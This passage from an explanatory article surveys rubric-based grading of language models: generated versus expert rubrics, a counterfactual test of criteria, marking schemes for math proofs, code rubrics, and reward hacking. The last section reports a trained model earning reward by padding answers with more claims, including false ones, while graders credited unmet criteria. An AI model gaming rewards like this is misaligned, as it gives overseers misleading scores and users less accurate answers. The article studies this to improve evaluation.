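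Another user asks how much 120,000 in savings will grow to after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so a response that assumes 3% passes, while one that asks for the rate fails because it contains no number. A single reference answer likewise rewards guessing when a question has lost a necessary detail. The rubrics in both examples were written as if the question had an answer of the expected kind.

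Gemini 3 Flash graded with 58.0% accuracy using rubrics it wrote itself and 85.3% using the experts' rubrics. The gap was widest on safety questions, where the right response is often to refuse. One method scored 25.3% on them with its own rubrics and 91.3% with the experts', though only about 80 pairs test safety. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs in which the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

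The researchers also rated how strict individual criteria were and how necessary they were to the user's request. Even among the experts' criteria, 8.4% were strict but unnecessary, compared with 13.7% of the generated ones. Between 54% and 76% of generated criteria matched nothing in the experts' rubrics. Zhang and colleagues call this a hallucination rate, but some of the unmatched criteria may be reasonable points that the experts left out.

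### Testing whether a criterion is necessary

A developer can test a doubtful criterion by looking for a good answer that violates it. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) builds rubrics this way, adding criteria one at a time and comparing two pairs of responses for each.

In their example, the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the rubric already requires the answer 29. A model proposes a further criterion requiring the response to check the options in at least two separate steps.

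For the first pair, a model writes a response that meets the new criterion. The response shows that 21 and 27 have factors, then that 29 does not. The model then edits the response as little as possible to violate the criterion, which leaves only the answer. A grader prefers the original, so the criterion seems useful. But the grader may have been reacting to the loss of the whole justification, which the edit also removed.

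For the second pair, the model instead starts by writing the best response it can that violates the criterion but meets the rest of the rubric. Here, it notes that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3, which settles the question in one step. The model then edits this response to include two steps. The grader finds the two versions equally good, so meeting the criterion doesn't improve a strong answer. A criterion enters the rubric only if the grader prefers the version that meets it in both pairs.

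Yang and colleagues tested the method on nine sets of response pairs, measuring how often the resulting rubric gave the better response a higher score.

| How the rubric was made | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model writes it in one attempt | 71.07% |
| First comparison only | 76.11% |
| Second comparison only | 77.25% |
| Both comparisons | 79.24% |

Starting from a good answer that violates the criterion was slightly more useful on its own than starting from one that meets it. Three Qwen models trained with these rubrics also scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher on Arena-Hard than when trained with the best competing rubrics.

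The researchers compare sample responses because training a separate policy on every candidate rubric would cost too much. To justify the shortcut, they use an idealised model of training, in which the trained policy always satisfies the rubric r and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original policy π. The result is

π_r(y | x) = π(y | x, y satisfies r)

In this model, we can rank two rubrics without training on either, because comparing the original policy's responses that satisfy each rubric gives the same order as comparing the trained policies. The formula also implies that an unnecessary criterion can eliminate good answers, because the trained policy never produces a response that violates the rubric. If the gardening rubric requires nematodes, for example, the trained policy never recommends hand-picking alone. Real training doesn't remove such responses entirely, but it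 does make them less likely.

Some unnecessary criteria may still pass the second comparison. A model could make the hand-picking answer satisfy "Recommends nematodes" by adding a sentence that suggests them too. The gardener would then have two methods, and a grader might reasonably prefer the longer answer. The test shows whether meeting a criterion improves a response, not whether a good response needs it. The test also depends on the model finding a strong alternative and the grader recognising it.

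### Proofs that take another route

Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which Lean can't check, are hard to grade with rubrics because a valid proof may share no steps with the reference.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, collected 435 proofs that language models wrote for 145 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the reference solutions for each problem into a 7-point marking scheme. Experts graded the proofs with these schemes and judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and high-quality.

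One problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a root that is not a real number. Its scheme follows the reference solution:

- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case
- 2 points for using the pigeonhole principle to show that two related polynomials both have a zero coefficient in the same position
- 2 points for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row
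- 2 points for proving that such a polynomial cannot have all distinct real roots

The scheme accepts either of two arguments for the last step, because the reference solution gives both, but the scheme lists no alternative to the two middle steps. If a grader applied it literally, a complete proof without those steps could earn at most 3 points out of 7, the same as an attempt that stopped less than halfway.

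Ma and colleagues told their experts to treat the marking scheme as a guide to the expected solution and to give proper credit for valid proofs by other methods. They also wrote several sets of instructions for model graders. Under the normal version, a grader can match the steps of another valid approach to checkpoints of equal value. A strict version requires the grader to penalise any departure from the scheme. A few sentences in the prompt can therefore determine whether the same marking scheme is used as a flexible guide or as a single reference.

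The marking schemes made model graders more accurate. The table shows how far OpenAI's o3 was from the experts' scores on the 7-point scale. A positive bias means o3 was too generous on average.

| Material given to o3 | Average error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 |

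With only the marking scheme, o3 graded somewhat too harshly. All six graders in the study gave higher scores when they also had the reference solution, so having one particular solution did not make them stricter overall.

However, these averages combine all kinds of proof, and most of the proofs were flawed. Even the strongest model scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems. Suppose 5% of the proofs were complete but used another method, and a grader gave each of them 3 points instead of 7. This would lower the average bias by only 0.2 points, which slightly high scores for flawed proofs could offset. To measure the error on alternative proofs, researchers would have to identify those proofs and report their scores separately.

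Such schemes already supply training rewards. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs, using about 5,000 problems with 7-point marking schemes from Gemini 3 Pro. A small model, GPT-OSS-20B, graded 16 attempts at each problem with a prompt adapted from Ma and colleagues. This training, combined with training on another model's proofs, brought the 4-billion-parameter model to 40% on one set of olympiad proofs and 45% on the problems Ma and colleagues had collected, well above other models of its size.

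The schemes here help mainly by giving partial credit, so the model has something to learn from when no attempt is complete. If the grader scored unfamiliar methods too low, GRPO would discourage them whenever another attempt in the group followed the scheme more closely. The scores don't show whether this happened, because a model can score well using only the expected methods.

### Rubrics for code

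Rubrics may also help when tests enforce a detail that the task description leaves open. Gerek and colleagues propose rubrics grounded in the code repository that a grader can use to assess a patch without running it.

In the Django task whose test accepts only "0-0-0", a criterion that asked whether the form treats the oversized date like other invalid dates would accept the 13 patches that extended the existing error handling. A criterion that asked for "0-0-0" would wrongly reject them, as the test does. Reading the repository helps because existing code can show which behaviour is reasonable when neither the description nor the reference patch settles it. But a grader that doesn't run the patch could overlook a bug that a test would catch.

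### When more content earns more reward

Rubrics can also accept answers they should reject. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two causes: graders that apply a rubric wrongly, and rubrics that leave out part of what makes an answer good. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions and checked the results with a panel of three frontier models.

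Graders sometimes miss criteria that a response has met. On medical questions, GPT-OSS-120B marked a criterion unmet when the panel judged it met in 3.2% of all judgements, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 6.8%. The false negative rates are higher, because they are shares of only the criteria that were met. The untrained model satisfied roughly 30% of its rubrics by weight. If a similar share of criteria was met here, the two graders missed about 11% and 23% of the met criteria, respectively. However, a missed criterion usually removes only part of a response's reward, while a rejection under exact matching removes all of it.

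The opposite error, giving credit for criteria that a response did not meet, did more damage in training. The researchers examined criteria that the policy had just begun to satisfy, according to the grader supplying the rewards. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the three panel members unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits on medical questions early in training and 65% by the end. Typical mistakes included accepting half of a two-part requirement and giving credit for a claim that the response only implied. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Plesner and colleagues found that a cheap grader can be good enough for training with rubrics, but the choice of cheap grader matters.

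A better grader did not solve the second problem. The researchers had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a 7-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

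The rubrics' content suggests why. Criteria that check whether something is present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that forbid something undesirable or check whether claims are true. During training, the model went from satisfying 27.6% of the presence criteria to satisfying 42.5%, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the other group. Its answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this link as a correlation, because they did not train a model on rubrics with a different balance of criteria.

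A rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer should include, but not every way an answer might mislead. Working from a reference answer can worsen this imbalance, since each statement in it can become another criterion that rewards inclusion. A policy can then earn reward by mentioning everything that any criterion might cover. In the gardening example, a response that recommends nematodes, hand-picking and several useless remedies would score at least as well as one that explains a single good method.

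This also affects the evidence for rubrics. About 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics goes to presence criteria. The medical model's HealthBench score was still rising when training ended, even though the panel, judging without rubrics, preferred the original model's answers. Gunjal and colleagues and Tkachenko and colleagues both use higher HealthBench scores as evidence of better training. Higher scores may therefore partly reflect answers that are more complete but less accurate.

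Adding model-written criteria for common mistakes may not be enough to solve this problem. Gunjal and colleagues trained models with and without such criteria in their rubrics, and both scored 37.2% on HealthBench. They suggest that models writing rubrics have trouble anticipating which mistakes matter. The benchmark may also be part of the reason, because a test that mostly rewards including content would capture little of the benefit of avoiding errors.
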